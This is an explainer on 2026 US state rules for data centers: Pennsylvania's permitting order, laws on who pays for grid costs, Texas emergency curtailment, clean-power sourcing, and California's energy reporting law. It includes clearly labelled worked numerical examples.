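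*Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) took effect on 18 August. It sets up two routes to a state environmental permit for data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW.

On the first route, the developer notifies the Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) that it will follow GRID, meets with officials and signs a consent order, a binding agreement with the agency. DEP then reviews each application as it arrives. It can't issue a permit until the developer proves that the project fits the local comprehensive plan and has all its local zoning approvals.

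A developer who won't sign takes the second route. DEP doesn't open the application until the project has its local approvals and any authorization it needs to withdraw water or discharge wastewater. DEP must then review every necessary application before it issues any permit. These developers also lose the benefit of two state programs that promise timely decisions.

The second route is easy to miss because *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) stated at the top that DEP would evaluate applications "only if" developers had made a binding commitment to GRID, and explained the route for other developers only further down. *What Shapiro's new data center order does* (Meyer, 2026) notes that a developer could technically still build without an agreement, though the administration considers this extremely unlikely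 because permitting a large project all at once is so difficult.

Local approval is harder to avoid, since both routes require it. Developers always needed it to build, but Meyer explains that they could previously get state permits and start moving earth before the zoning vote. David Sanko, who heads the state association of township supervisors, said officials can feel pressured to approve a project once work has begun. E&E News' *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* concluded that the order will effectively halt new projects that local officials oppose. That is probably a bigger change for siting than anything in GRID.

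### Which parts of Pennsylvania's rules are law

Most of these Pennsylvania rules rest on an executive order, and a statute directly supports only part of the package, although McGuireWoods told clients that the state had "enacted" the rules.

| Part | Source of its force | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report on energy and water use | Statute (the Fiscal Code) | Operating data centers |
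| Local approval before a state permit | Executive order | DEP, and so any project above 25 MW that applies after 18 August 2026 |
| GRID commitments | Signed consent order | Developers who choose to sign |
| GRID as a condition of the sales tax exemption | Executive order and agency guidelines; the exemption itself is in a statute | New applicants for the exemption |
| Ban on nondisclosure agreements | Executive order | State agencies under the governor |
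| Cutting data centers' power first in an emergency | None yet; a state lawyer will press the utility commission for it | Nobody yet |

Pennsylvania's legislature passed the reporting duty with the budget, according to a letter to Governor Shapiro from two environmental groups, the Better Path Coalition and No False Climate Solutions PA (2026). That makes Pennsylvania the 23rd state with a law on data center siting, power or water since January 2025. The total that includes governors' actions stays at 28 because Pennsylvania was already in it.

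A developer's promises become enforceable once it signs a consent order. Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) describes DEP's 33-page template, under which developers offer the local government a benefit agreement, whereas the May standards called for only good-faith discussions. The template proposes penalties of $25,000 to $100,000 per megawatt per day for breaking the main energy commitments, or $2.5 million to $10 million a day for a 100 MW data center, although DEP can negotiate the amounts project by project. Other violations would cost $25,000 a day. The developer also gives up the right to challenge the agreement's contents.

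The tax condition looks more open to a lawsuit. Shapiro had asked legislators to add it, and after they didn't, his order directed the Department of Revenue to add it through the program's guidelines. The order cites a tax code section on the department's forms and procedures, and an opponent could argue that a new eligibility test is more than a procedure. Local approval may be easier to defend because an existing planning law already directs state agencies to consider local plans and zoning. Asked whether the order was within his powers, Shapiro answered, "Without question." The order also contains a clause that would keep the rest in effect if a court struck down one part.

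### The case for statewide standards

Supporters mostly want a state minimum that local governments can add to. A township may have only a few part-time officials to judge a project worth billions of dollars. A standard list of studies and commitments gives those officials a starting point, and makes it harder for a developer to seek out a township that doesn't ask about problems such as noise. John Smith, a commissioner in Hampden Township, called Pennsylvania's order "another layer of protection" that still leaves decisions to the community.

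They also argue that standards discourage speculation. According to the governor's office, public databases listed over 100 data center projects in Pennsylvania, but only 58 had discussed permits with DEP, 15 had applied for at least one, and five had everything needed for their first phase. Residents had been fighting over many projects that might never have been built. Requiring developers to win local approval first should deter some of these proposals, but the order doesn't stop anyone from announcing one.

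Why not just draw the map, then? Sam Robinson, a deputy chief of staff to Shapiro, told a state board that siting should remain a local power, but that the state didn't want to say there was nowhere a data center could go. Parts of Pennsylvania have one house per square mile, he said, and a data center there might bother nobody. That is a fair argument for judging projects one at a time, though an empty area may also have no spare power or water. (States differ on how firmly to protect the local decision: Florida's SB 484 preserves it, while West Virginia's 2025 law takes much of it away for data centers the state certifies.)

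### The industry's objections

Developers' main complaint is that strict states will lose investment. The Data Center Coalition made that argument against SB 730, according to *Mid-day Briefing*. The day after the signing, the gas industry trade site Marcellus Drilling News declared in *Shapiro EO Slams Brakes on PA Data Centers, Gas Plants Too* (2026) that Shapiro had "just destroyed" the state's AI data center industry, though it was too soon for anyone to know that. Morgan Lewis argued more carefully that developers want land with power and permits ready now, so delay may lead some of them to reconsider Pennsylvania.

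Prisco reported in May that Ohio, Indiana, Iowa and Nebraska were absorbing projects displaced from Virginia, New York and New Jersey, but that even those markets were tightening, which makes moving less attractive. She also found that developers who are open about their plans and offer community benefits are winning approval, while secretive developers are being denied zoning. If she is right, GRID's rules on public engagement burden developers less than they seem to, because developers would need to do much of the same work to get local permission anyway.

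The cost of the energy commitments is harder to dismiss, but seven of the largest AI companies had already signed a voluntary White House pledge to supply their own power and pay for grid upgrades. For those companies, Pennsylvania added penalties for breaking a promise they had already made, but its job targets, clean-energy percentages and pollution controls go beyond the pledge.

A more practical objection concerns the order of decisions. The law firm Saul Ewing notes that when a developer doesn't sign a consent order, the township has to vote without input from DEP's environmental review. A rule meant to strengthen local control can therefore leave local officials less informed about what they are approving. Signing avoids that problem, but DEP may then spend public money reviewing a project that the township rejects. The two environmental groups raised this issue in their letter.

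Those groups, and others like them, think the state rules are too weak. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Many States Are Moving to Regulate Data Centers* says that SB 730 gives North Carolinians "merely the pretense of protection" and ignores the 23 jurisdictions that had already said no to data centers. The letter to Shapiro complained that his order mentions noise only once, in its preamble. The order's template agreement also requires developers to seek public comment on noise and offer a benefit agreement that addresses it, but it leaves any noise limit to local negotiation.

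The letter also asked what happens to neighboring communities that want to contest an approval. A data center near a township border may be closer to homes in the next township than to those in its own. Pennsylvania's template requires the developer to consult adjoining jurisdictions, but only the township where the data center is built can approve the zoning. That may be the best argument for a statewide noise or distance limit, which would protect people on both sides of the border. Neither Pennsylvania's order nor Virginia's law contains such a limit.

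## Who must pay for the power and the grid connections?

The main state laws on data centers' power are based on the principle that a large new customer should pay the costs it causes. They vary widely in how large a data center must be before they apply and in which costs they count. Several are also weaker than the summaries published when governors signed them.

### How a data center's costs reach household bills

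A privately owned utility pays for a new power line or plant with money from lenders and shareholders, then recovers the cost from customers over decades. The state utility commission decides which costs the utility may recover. It adds a return for investors, divides the total among classes of customers such as households, shops and factories, and approves rates that should bring in each class's share.

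If a substation serves only one data center, the commission can charge that data center for it. But a new transmission line for a data center may also make supply more reliable in the next town. Commissions usually divide the cost of shared equipment by a formula, often based on how much power each customer class draws when demand is highest. Households can then pay part of the cost of a line that the utility would not have built without the data center.

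Growing demand can also raise costs through power purchases. Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, belongs to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions for "capacity", the ability to produce power when customers need it. It pays power plants to be available in a future year, and utilities bear the cost. The price tends to rise when demand grows faster than supply.

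During the debate over Virginia's SB 253, the Fredericksburg Free Press reported that the bill might shift the costs of capacity and local distribution lines onto data centers. In February, the public broadcaster WHRO (2026) quoted a speaker who said all of Dominion's customers were paying such costs under the rules at the time.

A data center that never opens can cost other customers more than one that does, because the utility may already have built a substation for it. A "stranded cost" is the amount left unpaid when an expected customer doesn't come or leaves early. The state's utility commission must then either make shareholders absorb the loss or let the utility collect it from the remaining customers. Regulators are worried enough about this problem that the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission produced a 68-page study of how other states handle it, *Large Load Policy & Technical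 Analysis Survey* (2026).

### Separate classes and direct charges

Oregon's HB 3546 (2025) directs the state's utility commission to put users of 20 MW or more in a separate class, according to *State Regulation of Data Centers in 2026* (2026), an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The commission can then base these users' rates on what it costs to serve them as a group. Minnesota's HF 16 (2025) requires new large customers as a group to cover all their grid costs, according to the Columbia Center on Global Energy Policy.

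A separate rate class protects households from data centers' costs, but one data center may still help pay for another's. If one needs a long new line and another sits beside a substation with spare capacity, both may pay the same rate.

Direct assignment deals with that problem by billing each data center for the equipment it needs. The customer often makes this payment, called a contribution in aid of construction, before construction starts. Florida's SB 484 lets the utility return some or all of the money over time. A refund can be fair if other customers later use the same equipment, but one that is too large would shift the cost back to them.

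Commissions can often order such terms without a new law. In 2025, Ohio's regulators decided that data centers must pay more up front for their power, according to a press release from California State Senator Steve Padilla's office. A law makes the policy harder for a later commission to drop, and it can apply to utilities the commission doesn't normally regulate.

### Minimum payments, long contracts and deposits

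A separate class doesn't help much if the utility builds for 300 MW and the data center uses half of it. Many large-load tariffs therefore include a minimum payment, or "floor", which charges the customer for a set share of the power it reserved, even if it uses less. A South Carolina bill that has not become law would require the customer to pay its fair share based on the power it requested, "regardless of actual usage".

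Take an invented data center that reserves 300 MW at $10 per kilowatt per month. A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, so the full charge is 300,000 × $10 × 12, or $36 million a year. The table shows what it would pay at different levels of demand, with and without a floor at 80% of the reserved amount. (It leaves out the separate charge for the energy itself.)

| Power the data center draws | Yearly charge, no floor | Yearly charge, 80% floor |
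|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | $36 million | $36 million |
| 270 MW | $32.4 million | $32.4 million |
| 150 MW | $18 million | $28.8 million |
| None | $0 | $28.8 million |

The floor makes no difference to a data center that draws at least 240 MW. If the data center draws 150 MW, the floor brings in an extra $10.8 million a year, but the utility is still $7.2 million short of the full charge. Even a fairly strict floor can therefore leave a shortfall for shareholders or other customers to cover.

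The minimum payments also end when the contract does. Oregon's law requires new large users to sign contracts of at least ten years, and Oklahoma's HB 2992 also sets a ten-year term. If the hypothetical data center closed four years into a ten-year contract, its minimum payments for the remaining six years would total $172.8 million. An exit fee, or early termination fee, collects some or all of that sum at once.

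Ten years is short compared with the life of this kind of equipment, as transmission lines commonly last 40 years or more. Unless the utility recovers most of its money early, it is relying on the data center to stay or on another large customer to replace it.

Collecting the exit fee may also be difficult. Developers often set up a separate company for each project, and a company whose only asset is a failed data center may have no money to pay. Deposits, bank guarantees and other security are meant to cover that risk. Under Idaho's HB 911, the commission can approve a contract only if the customer provides enough security to protect others from stranded costs.

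Florida's SB 484 lists nearly all of these tools as options. Under the statute's cost section, Florida Legislature's *Large load tariffs for public electric utilities* (2026), the commission "may approve" tariffs that use them. The law requires only that each large customer bear its full cost of service and that other ratepayers not bear the risk that it fails to pay. Utilities had until 1 October 2026 to file their tariffs, so the size of any floor in Florida depends on what the commission approves.

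### Which data centers the laws cover

| Law | Size at which it applies | What the data center must pay |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota SB 135 (2026) | 10 MW | All costs "fairly attributed" to it, including after it leaves |
| Oregon HB 3546 (2025) | 20 MW | Grid costs it causes, with a contract of at least ten years |
| Virginia SB 253 / HB 1393 (2026) | 25 MW and a 75% load factor; Dominion only | No fixed list; the commission must guard against subsidies |
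| Maryland Utility RELIEF Act (2026) | 25 MW and a 60% load factor | Connection upgrades, and other costs the commission assigns |
| Florida SB 484 (2026) | 50 MW | Full cost of service |
| Idaho HB 911 (2026) | An increase of 50 MW within five years | Full cost of service, backed by financial security |
| Tennessee SB 2128 / HB 1847 (2026) | 50 MW in the first three years | Lines and substations, with exceptions |
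| Oklahoma HB 2992 (2026) | 75 MW | All costs allocated to it, for at least ten years |
| Alabama SB 270 (2026) | 150 MW | The extra costs of serving it |
| California SB 1168 (2026) | None | Nothing yet; the commission must study the question |

An 80 MW data center would exceed Virginia's 25 MW threshold and Oklahoma's 75 MW threshold, but not Alabama's 150 MW threshold. The test in Alabama's SB 270 therefore wouldn't apply, though the state's commission could still use its general powers over the data center's contract.

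Virginia's rule depends on load factor as well as size. Load factor is a customer's average demand as a percentage of its peak. An 80 MW data center that averages 64 MW has a load factor of 80% and meets Virginia's 75% requirement. If it averages 52 MW, its load factor is 65%, which is too low for Virginia's rule but high enough for Maryland's. Data centers tend to run steadily, so most large ones probably qualify in both states once they are full. A new one that is still installing servers might not, unless its contract is based on a higher expected load factor.

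Maryland's 2025 law set the threshold for its large-load tariff at 100 MW and an 80% load factor, so it would not have covered an 80 MW data center. The 2026 Utility RELIEF Act lowered both figures so that more small data centers would pay the tariff, according to *Every Single Thing in Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act of 2026*, a guide from the climate advocacy group CCAN Action Fund.

Oklahoma's rule has a gap for developers who bring their own power plant. The Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state regulator, explains in *Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026* (2026) that the law covers new facilities adding at least 75 MW after 1 July 2026 but excludes entities that build generation for behind-the-meter projects. The exclusion makes sense if the project never uses the grid. If the developer wants the utility to provide backup in case the turbines fail, the utility still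 has costs, and some other rule would have to cover them.

A threshold also gives developers a reason to split up a project. Florida forbids customers from dividing the load at one location into smaller connections, and it counts the load of all tenants in a building together. Idaho adds up increases over five years, so a data center that connects 40 MW in 2027 and another 40 MW in 2029 would be covered. Neither law stops a company from building two 40 MW data centers in different towns, but those might not strain any one part of the grid as much.

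Large factories can meet the same thresholds. Virginia let manufacturers and warehouses with at least 200 workers at a site stay on their old rates if they chose to do so by 1 July 2026. This exception expressly excludes data storage.

### Which costs count

The Alabama Legislature's *SB270* (2026) counts only incremental costs, which it defines as costs the utility would not incur without the data center's contract, including fuel and taxes. A data center that pays only that amount doesn't raise anyone else's bill, but it also contributes nothing toward the cost of the existing lines and plants it relies on.

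The bill therefore also requires the contract to "promote positive benefits" to the utility's other customers. The commission can consider whether the contract could lower their costs or make the power system more efficient. It can also consider local economic growth, so a contract could conceivably meet this requirement without making anyone's electricity cheaper. SB 270 took effect on 1 October.

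Florida and Idaho require the data center to pay its full cost of service. Florida's version explicitly includes connections, incremental transmission and generation, maintenance and anything else needed to serve the customer. Full cost of service normally also includes a share of the existing system, so it should usually protect households better than Alabama's basic test. That protection depends largely on how the commission calculates the share.

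Idaho's "no harm test" is less strict than its name suggests, because the law doesn't directly say that a contract fails if the test predicts a rate increase. Idaho Legislature's *New large load and ratepayer protection*, the text of HB 911 in the state code, defines the test as an assessment of how a new large load will affect existing customers' rates. The utility must include it when filing the contract, and the commission has 270 days to decide. The commission must approve the contract if service to other customers is expected to stay as good and as reliable, and the data center pays its full cost.

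An earlier, stricter bill in the Idaho Legislature defined "no rate increase" as no rise in any existing customer class's rates, charges or total bill compared with what they would have been without the new load. HB 911 only requires the commission to issue orders that give "reasonable assurance" against higher rates. It also lets the commission revisit the data center's charges in each later rate case, which matters because a forecast made before construction could easily be wrong.

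Representative Brad Boles, who sponsored Oklahoma's HB2992, said data centers would have to pay for wires, poles, substations and power plants (Lee, 2026, *Oklahoma bill pushes grid costs to data center companies*). The law also makes them cover costs that would otherwise go unrecovered if they leave or reduce their demand, according to BillTrack50's *OK HB2992* (2026). The state's two largest utilities were already preparing large-load tariffs when the governor signed it in May, according to KGOU's *Stitt signs bill to prevent higher utility costs from data centers* (2026).

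South Dakota has the lowest threshold, 10 MW, and one of the shortest texts. The South Dakota Legislature's *An Act to protect residents from increased utility costs and utility shortages* (SB 135) requires electricity providers to keep separate terms for data centers. Under those terms, a data center reimburses all costs "fairly attributed" to it, even if it leaves or cuts its power use. The act doesn't define "fairly", so utilities and regulators will have to decide what it means.

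Maryland leaves even more to its commission. The Utility RELIEF Act lets the commission decide which costs to assign during tariff proceedings, according to the Maryland Tech Council (2026), an industry group. That flexibility could help the state respond to new kinds of cost, but it also means data centers and consumer advocates will probably argue over costs again before the commission.

### What changed before the laws passed

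Tennessee's law is much narrower than the original bill, which would have made a data center of any size pay for all the infrastructure it needed, including roads and water pipes. That bill would also have barred utilities from raising other customers' rates because of data center demand. Before any rate increase, a utility would have had to publish a written finding that data centers weren't the cause.

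An amendment to the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1847* (2026) replaced all of that with a ban on subsidies. A city or utility may not absorb the cost of lines, substations and similar electrical equipment that serves a data center of 50 MW or more. The ban doesn't cover power plants, so a utility could still spread the cost of new generation among its customers. ION Analytics' summary, that data centers pay for any utility infrastructure they need, fits the original bill better.

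Some House Democrats voted against the bill because it lets utilities spread part of the cost across the wider system, according to Lawrenceburg Now's *New Tennessee law requires data centers to pay for their own electricity*. The exception is fairly narrow on paper. It applies only if the work goes beyond what the data center needs, is usable for other customers, follows the utility's normal policies, and involves repairing or replacing equipment that someone other than the utility originally paid for.

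A more important limit may be the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies nearly all of the state's local utilities. TVA's terms and rates prevail if the new law conflicts with them.

Virginia's SB 253 also lost its most direct provision. A February amendment in the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have had Dominion propose that the class of large, steady users pay all of its net capacity costs. That provision is missing from the final text, which legislators approved in April after the governor recommended changes. (The bill's page on BillTrack50 still describes the earlier version.)

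The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend and reenact § 56-585.1:2* (2026), directs the commission to "take all measures to reasonably ensure" that other customers don't subsidize these users. The act doesn't assign any particular cost to anyone, and it applies when the commission sets Dominion's generation and distribution rates. It doesn't mention transmission or protect customers of Appalachian Power, the state's other large private utility.

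California's SB 1168 changed the most. The April version, described in the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1168* (2026), would have put a surcharge on every kilowatt-hour used by data centers of 20 MW or more, to help pay for utilities' wildfire costs. By June the surcharge was gone. The version Governor Newsom signed requires the commission only to "assess opportunities" for rates under which data centers would pay a reasonable share. GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 1168* (2026), prints the signed text in full, but its summary still describes the surcharge.

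California households get more protection from SB 886 and AB 2383. Both houses passed the bills on 31 August, and Maxwell lists them among the seven September laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), they require the commission to create special rates for data centers and to charge them for grid upgrades that their connections trigger. Pillsbury also lists minimum payments, credit requirements and early termination charges. A data center with its own zero-emission power can reduce what it owes for new generation, but only by the amount that power contributes.

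South Dakota's HB 1038 lets the state's Public Utilities Commission charge a data center for the work of reviewing its electricity contract. The money goes into a commission fund, so this is hardly a cost-allocation law. ION Analytics read it as an order to evaluate the cost of serving data centers, probably because it misunderstood the word "assess", which in South Dakota Legislature's *An Act to allow the Public Utilities Commission to assess actual costs* (2026) means to bill someone. SB 135 is the law that protects other customers from the cost of serving data centers.

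### Do data centers raise household bills?

Data centers can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending mainly on whether the grid has spare capacity. According to findings drafted for California's SB 57 in 2025 and reproduced by LegiPlex, sharing fixed costs across more demand can lower what each customer pays. Much of a utility's spending doesn't change with use, so a new customer who needs no new equipment reduces everyone else's share.

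Another invented example shows how a new data center can either lower or raise other customers' bills. Suppose a utility has $900 million a year in fixed costs and sells 9 million megawatt-hours, so fixed costs come to $100 per megawatt-hour. A data center then buys another 1 million megawatt-hours a year. If the existing system can supply it, the figure falls to $90. If the utility has to spend an extra $200 million a year on new plants and lines, and everyone pays the same rate, it rises to $110. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay $100 less a year in the first case and $100 more in the second.

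Each side of the political argument tends to describe only one of these cases. California's *SB 57* includes both, warning in another passage that bad management could leave ratepayers paying for stranded assets. A cost-allocation law tries to keep the benefit of the extra sales while billing the data center for the new equipment.

There is some evidence that other customers in Virginia were already paying part of the cost of serving data centers. Senator Louise Lucas, who sponsored SB 253, said its cost-shifting amendment was the only proposal she knew of that session that would reduce rates in the near term. Shifting those costs could lower other customers' rates only if they were paying some of them. But Lucas was promoting the bill, and shared costs don't prove a subsidy, because data centers pay into the same pool.

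Another Virginia bill, SB 339, would require the commission to decide by 1 January 2027 whether other customers unreasonably subsidize large users' transmission costs. PolicyRisk's *SCC; cost allocation proceedings for certain electric utilities, definitions* lists the bill as passed, but it isn't among the nine Virginia laws that ION Analytics counted in June, so its status is uncertain. California's SB 57 ordered a similar study, and legislators in both states were still asking how much data centers cost other customers while writing rules to prevent those costs.

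The industry usually answers that other factors affect electricity prices more than data centers do. Kelly Schulz, who runs the Maryland Tech Council, told The Daily Record (2026) that many factors drive Maryland's prices, most notably that the state imports 60% of its power, which raises transmission costs. That may well be true, but data centers can still contribute. Maryland buys power in the same regional market as Virginia, and demand from Virginia's data centers can raise the price of what Maryland imports.

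Some of the disputed costs are outside any single state's control. Maryland's commission can make a data center in Maryland pay for its own connection, but it can't bill one in Virginia. CCAN Action Fund notes that PJM was still working out how to allocate the cost of the new generation it needs.

California has a better case for considering sources of demand other than data centers. A California Legislature analysis of SB 1168 reports that data center demand has grown more gradually there than in some other states, and one state forecast shows electric vehicles as the largest driver of peak demand by 2045. Another state forecast shows data centers adding 1.8 gigawatts (1,800 MW) of demand by 2030, while the findings in SB 1168 itself put the figure at 2.3 gigawatts. Either increase would require a lot of new supply, though perhaps not as suddenly as in Virginia.

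South Dakota passed its law before hyperscale data centers had arrived. The South Dakota Legislative Research Council found none operating in the state, where the largest existing facility was a 30 MW cryptocurrency mine. The council warned in a memo that data center demand and harsh weather could together raise costs for residents. A rule may be worth having in such a state even if nobody's bill has risen yet, because exit fees are much easier to put into a contract before the utility builds anything.

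### The White House pledge and the House bill

State lawmakers have pointed to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the promise that seven of the largest AI companies made to the White House to pay for their own power and grid upgrades. Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Boles, Green Applaud Governor for Signing Bill Protecting Consumers from Rising Utility* (2026), a press release, presents HB 2992 as consistent with the pledge. In California, Senator Padilla's office said SB 886 would write the companies' voluntary commitment into law. Making data centers cover these costs is one of the few data center policies that a Republican governor in Oklahoma and a Democratic senator in California have both promoted.

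The pledge binds at most the companies that signed it. Many data centers belong to developers who lease them to those companies, and a developer that didn't sign could still ask the utility for ordinary terms. Even a company that wants to pay more usually needs a tariff or special contract that lets the utility charge it more, and a state commission generally has to approve those. So the pledge can't replace state rules, though it makes them easier to pass and perhaps easier for companies to accept.

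Congress has not settled who must pay. The House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider the question, but News From The States described no further step when it last updated its report on 18 September 2026. If the bill became law, it would matter most in states that have no large-load rule.

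## Do state rules limit or track how much power a data center uses?

No state caps the total amount of electricity a data center may use. State laws described as "rules on power consumption" usually govern when a data center can draw power from the grid, where its power comes from, or what its operator must report.

State legislatures considered more than 150 bills on data centers' energy use in the first months of 2026, according to McWard. The briefing lists four approaches: programs that manage demand, reporting requirements, impact studies and utility rate regulation. Under any of them, a developer that meets the conditions and pays for the power can use as much as its connection can carry.

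A data center's grid connection limits how much power it can draw. With a 100 MW connection, it can take at most 876,000 megawatt-hours a year from the grid, which is 100 MW for all 8,760 hours. But the developer and the utility agree on the size of the connection, and the developer can ask for a bigger one later. Thresholds in state laws, such as 75 MW, only determine which data centers must follow extra rules and don't cap how much power they use.

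### Mandatory cuts in Texas

Texas's SB 6 (2025) comes closest to limiting how much power a data center uses, because it lets the grid operator order one to cut its demand in an emergency. Engineers call this "curtailment", whether or not the customer agreed to it in advance.

The Texas law generally applies to customers that would draw at least 75 MW at one site. Before connecting, a developer must show that it controls the site, pay at least $100,000 for an initial grid study and put up financial security. It must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to drop this one. Without that disclosure, if a developer applied to three utilities to see which could connect a single 300 MW data center first, the utilities might plan for 900 MW in total. California's SB 886 (2026) has a similar disclosure rule, which also covers applications in other jurisdictions.

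In Texas, a shortage would unfold roughly like this:

1. Demand approaches what power plants can supply, perhaps because of a heat wave or because several plants have failed. The grid operator, ERCOT, calls on the reserves it has paid for, including customers that have agreed to cut back. SB 6 adds a new service of this kind, through which large customers can sell cuts ahead of an expected emergency.
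2. If reserves keep falling, ERCOT declares an emergency. Once it has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can have utilities tell large customers to start their backup generators or reduce their demand.
3. If supply still falls short, ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers so that the whole grid doesn't collapse. Utilities have usually done this by rotating blackouts among neighborhoods. Large data centers that connect after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power too.

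McWard calls SB 6's demand program mandatory, which fits the second and third steps, but the new service in the first step is voluntary, and ERCOT pays for it.

Even the mandatory cuts would hardly change a data center's annual consumption. If ERCOT cut off a 300 MW data center for 20 hours in a year, the data center would lose 6,000 megawatt-hours, about 0.2% of what it would use at full power all year. A data center that switches to its own diesel generators might not lose any. Its draw from the grid would fall to zero while its computers used as much electricity as before. (Governor Abbott's 2026 pause on new grid connections is a separate measure.)

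### Voluntary programs in Virginia and California

Virginia's HB 284 and its companion SB 371 (2026) require utilities to develop and offer "demand flexibility" programs for large customers. Data centers can choose whether to join, and those that do reduce their power use when the grid is strained or move it to another time.

A company training an AI model can often pause the work for a few hours, but someone using a chatbot or a payment system expects an immediate answer. A voluntary program lets each operator decide how much power it can give up, and the utility can offer a lower bill in return. But a utility can't plan around cuts that nobody has promised. It may be able to put off building a power plant if an operator signs a contract to cut a data center's use by 100 MW on the hottest afternoons, but not without that contract.

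California considered a mandate like Texas's and dropped it. Canary Media's *Major data center bills advance in California despite industry pushback* described an earlier version of SB 886 that would have forced data centers to stop drawing grid power during supply emergencies. Under the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 886* (2026) reproduces, a data center "may participate" in a new program if the program creates no net costs for other customers.

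### Rules on where the power comes from

A source rule can make a data center's electricity cleaner, or keep its demand off the public grid, without reducing the amount it uses.

A 2019 Washington law requires utilities to supply greenhouse-gas-neutral electricity by 2030, and electricity entirely from renewable or other non-emitting sources by 2045. SB 5982 (2026) ties large data centers to the state's clean-energy deadlines, according to ION Analytics. It probably matters most for data centers that don't buy power from the local utility, since the 2019 law already covers what the utility sells.

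California has similar targets for electricity sales: at least 60% renewable by the end of 2030 and 100% zero-carbon by the end of 2045, according to the California Senate Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee. In September, the governor's office said the state's new data center laws require new clean-energy supplies to be added to the grid, Xinhua reported.

A requirement that data centers use clean power is hard to find in the bills. An earlier version of SB 886 would have made data centers prefund contracts for new zero-carbon power, but the signed text doesn't. The governor's office may have had AB 2383 in mind. That law makes utilities and other electricity suppliers adopt generation tariffs for data centers, according to CalMatters' *AB 2383* (2026). Its discount for data centers with their own zero-emission supply encourages developers to choose clean power but doesn't require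 it.

SB 887 sets the strictest clean-power standard in California's package, but only for developers that choose the faster timetable for environmental lawsuits. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 887* (2026), their data centers must meet all their hourly needs with zero-carbon electricity within five years of opening, and 75% of that supply must be newly developed.

The word "hourly" makes the standard much harder to meet. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Its owner could match that total with solar power produced over ten hours of daylight, but the data center uses only 1,000 megawatt-hours in those ten hours. To match its use on an hourly basis, the other 1,400 have to come from batteries or from a source that runs at night, such as geothermal or nuclear. SB 887 also requires enough storage to run the data center at its forecast peak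 for four hours. In this example that is 400 megawatt-hours, which would cover less than a third of the night.

Colorado considered applying hourly matching much more widely. SB 26-102 would have covered new data centers above 30 MW from 2031, according to Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026). It would also have required the state's utility commission to decide by mid-2030 whether full hourly matching was feasible and, if not, to set a lower percentage. The state's data center bills failed at the end of the 2026 session.

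West Virginia's HB 2014 (2025) and HB 4983 (2026) are meant to make it easier for data centers to get their own power supply, including through microgrids, local networks that can run separately from the main grid. A microgrid can spare other customers the cost of new transmission lines, but one that runs on gas also adds a source of pollution near the site. *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (Bridges, 2026) reports that few bills on who pays for data centers' power require it to be renewable, so operators may choose gas turbines.

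Neither of Nebraska's two 2026 laws restricts how much electricity a data center uses. Both deal with private companies that want to build their own energy facilities in a state where publicly owned utilities supply nearly all the electricity. LB 1010 requires privately developed energy storage to have state approval and a contract with a public power utility. LB 1261 limits those utilities' use of eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for payment, to acquire privately owned power plants. A developer is more likely to pay for a plant if the local utility can't later take it over.

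### What operators must report

California's AB 1577, which Governor Newsom signed on 21 September 2026, is one of the most detailed reporting laws, but it is much weaker than the bill Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in January. Caltech's collection has the original text, and GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026) has the signed version.

| | As introduced, January 2026 | As enacted, September 2026 |
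|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center covered | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | 10 MW of electrical capacity |
| How often the operator reports | Every month | At least once a year, normally with figures for each month |
| Electricity | Total use, efficiency and on-site generation | The same, plus peak demand and energy storage |
| Clean power | Amounts from renewable, hydroelectric and nuclear sources | Nothing on purchased power |
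| Water | Total use, drinking water use and efficiency | Nothing |
| Estimates for the city or county before approval | The same information that goes to the state | Annual energy use, on-site generation and noise |
| What the state publishes | Anonymous, combined figures once a year | The same |

A 5 MW data center would have had to report under the original bill but doesn't have to under the law. The law also exempts publicly owned facilities, publicly funded research centers and telecommunications facilities. (Other laws in the September package cover water. GovBuddy's summary of AB 1577 still mentions it, but the signed text above which it appears says nothing about water use.)

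The less frequent schedule should lose little detail, because the annual filing should still show how demand changed from month to month. Losing the clean-power figures matters more. The state will know how much electricity each large data center used and how much it generated on site, but it won't learn under this law whether the purchased electricity came from gas plants or wind farms.

The California Energy Commission, which collects the reports, must also assess trends in data centers' electricity demand, starting with its 2029 energy policy report. The assessment must include a forecast and recommendations for reducing the strain on the grid.

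One of the figures operators must report is power usage effectiveness, or PUE. It is the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that every unit of electricity went to the computers, with none for cooling, lighting or losses in the wiring. PUE is useful for comparing how efficiently operators run their buildings, but a good score doesn't mean low consumption:

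| Invented data center | Computing equipment | Everything else | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, small | 20 MW | 10 MW | 30 MW | 1.5 |
| New, large | 300 MW | 30 MW | 330 MW | 1.1 |

The large data center has the better PUE but uses 11 times as much electricity. PUE can also get worse when consumption falls. A data center that uses 100 MW for computing and 20 MW for everything else has a PUE of 1.2. If new chips cut the computing load to 80 MW and the rest falls to 18 MW, the total drops from 120 MW to 98 MW, but the PUE rises to about 1.23. A state that collected only PUE could mistake this saving for a decline in performance, which is a good reason for AB 1577 to require total consumption as well.

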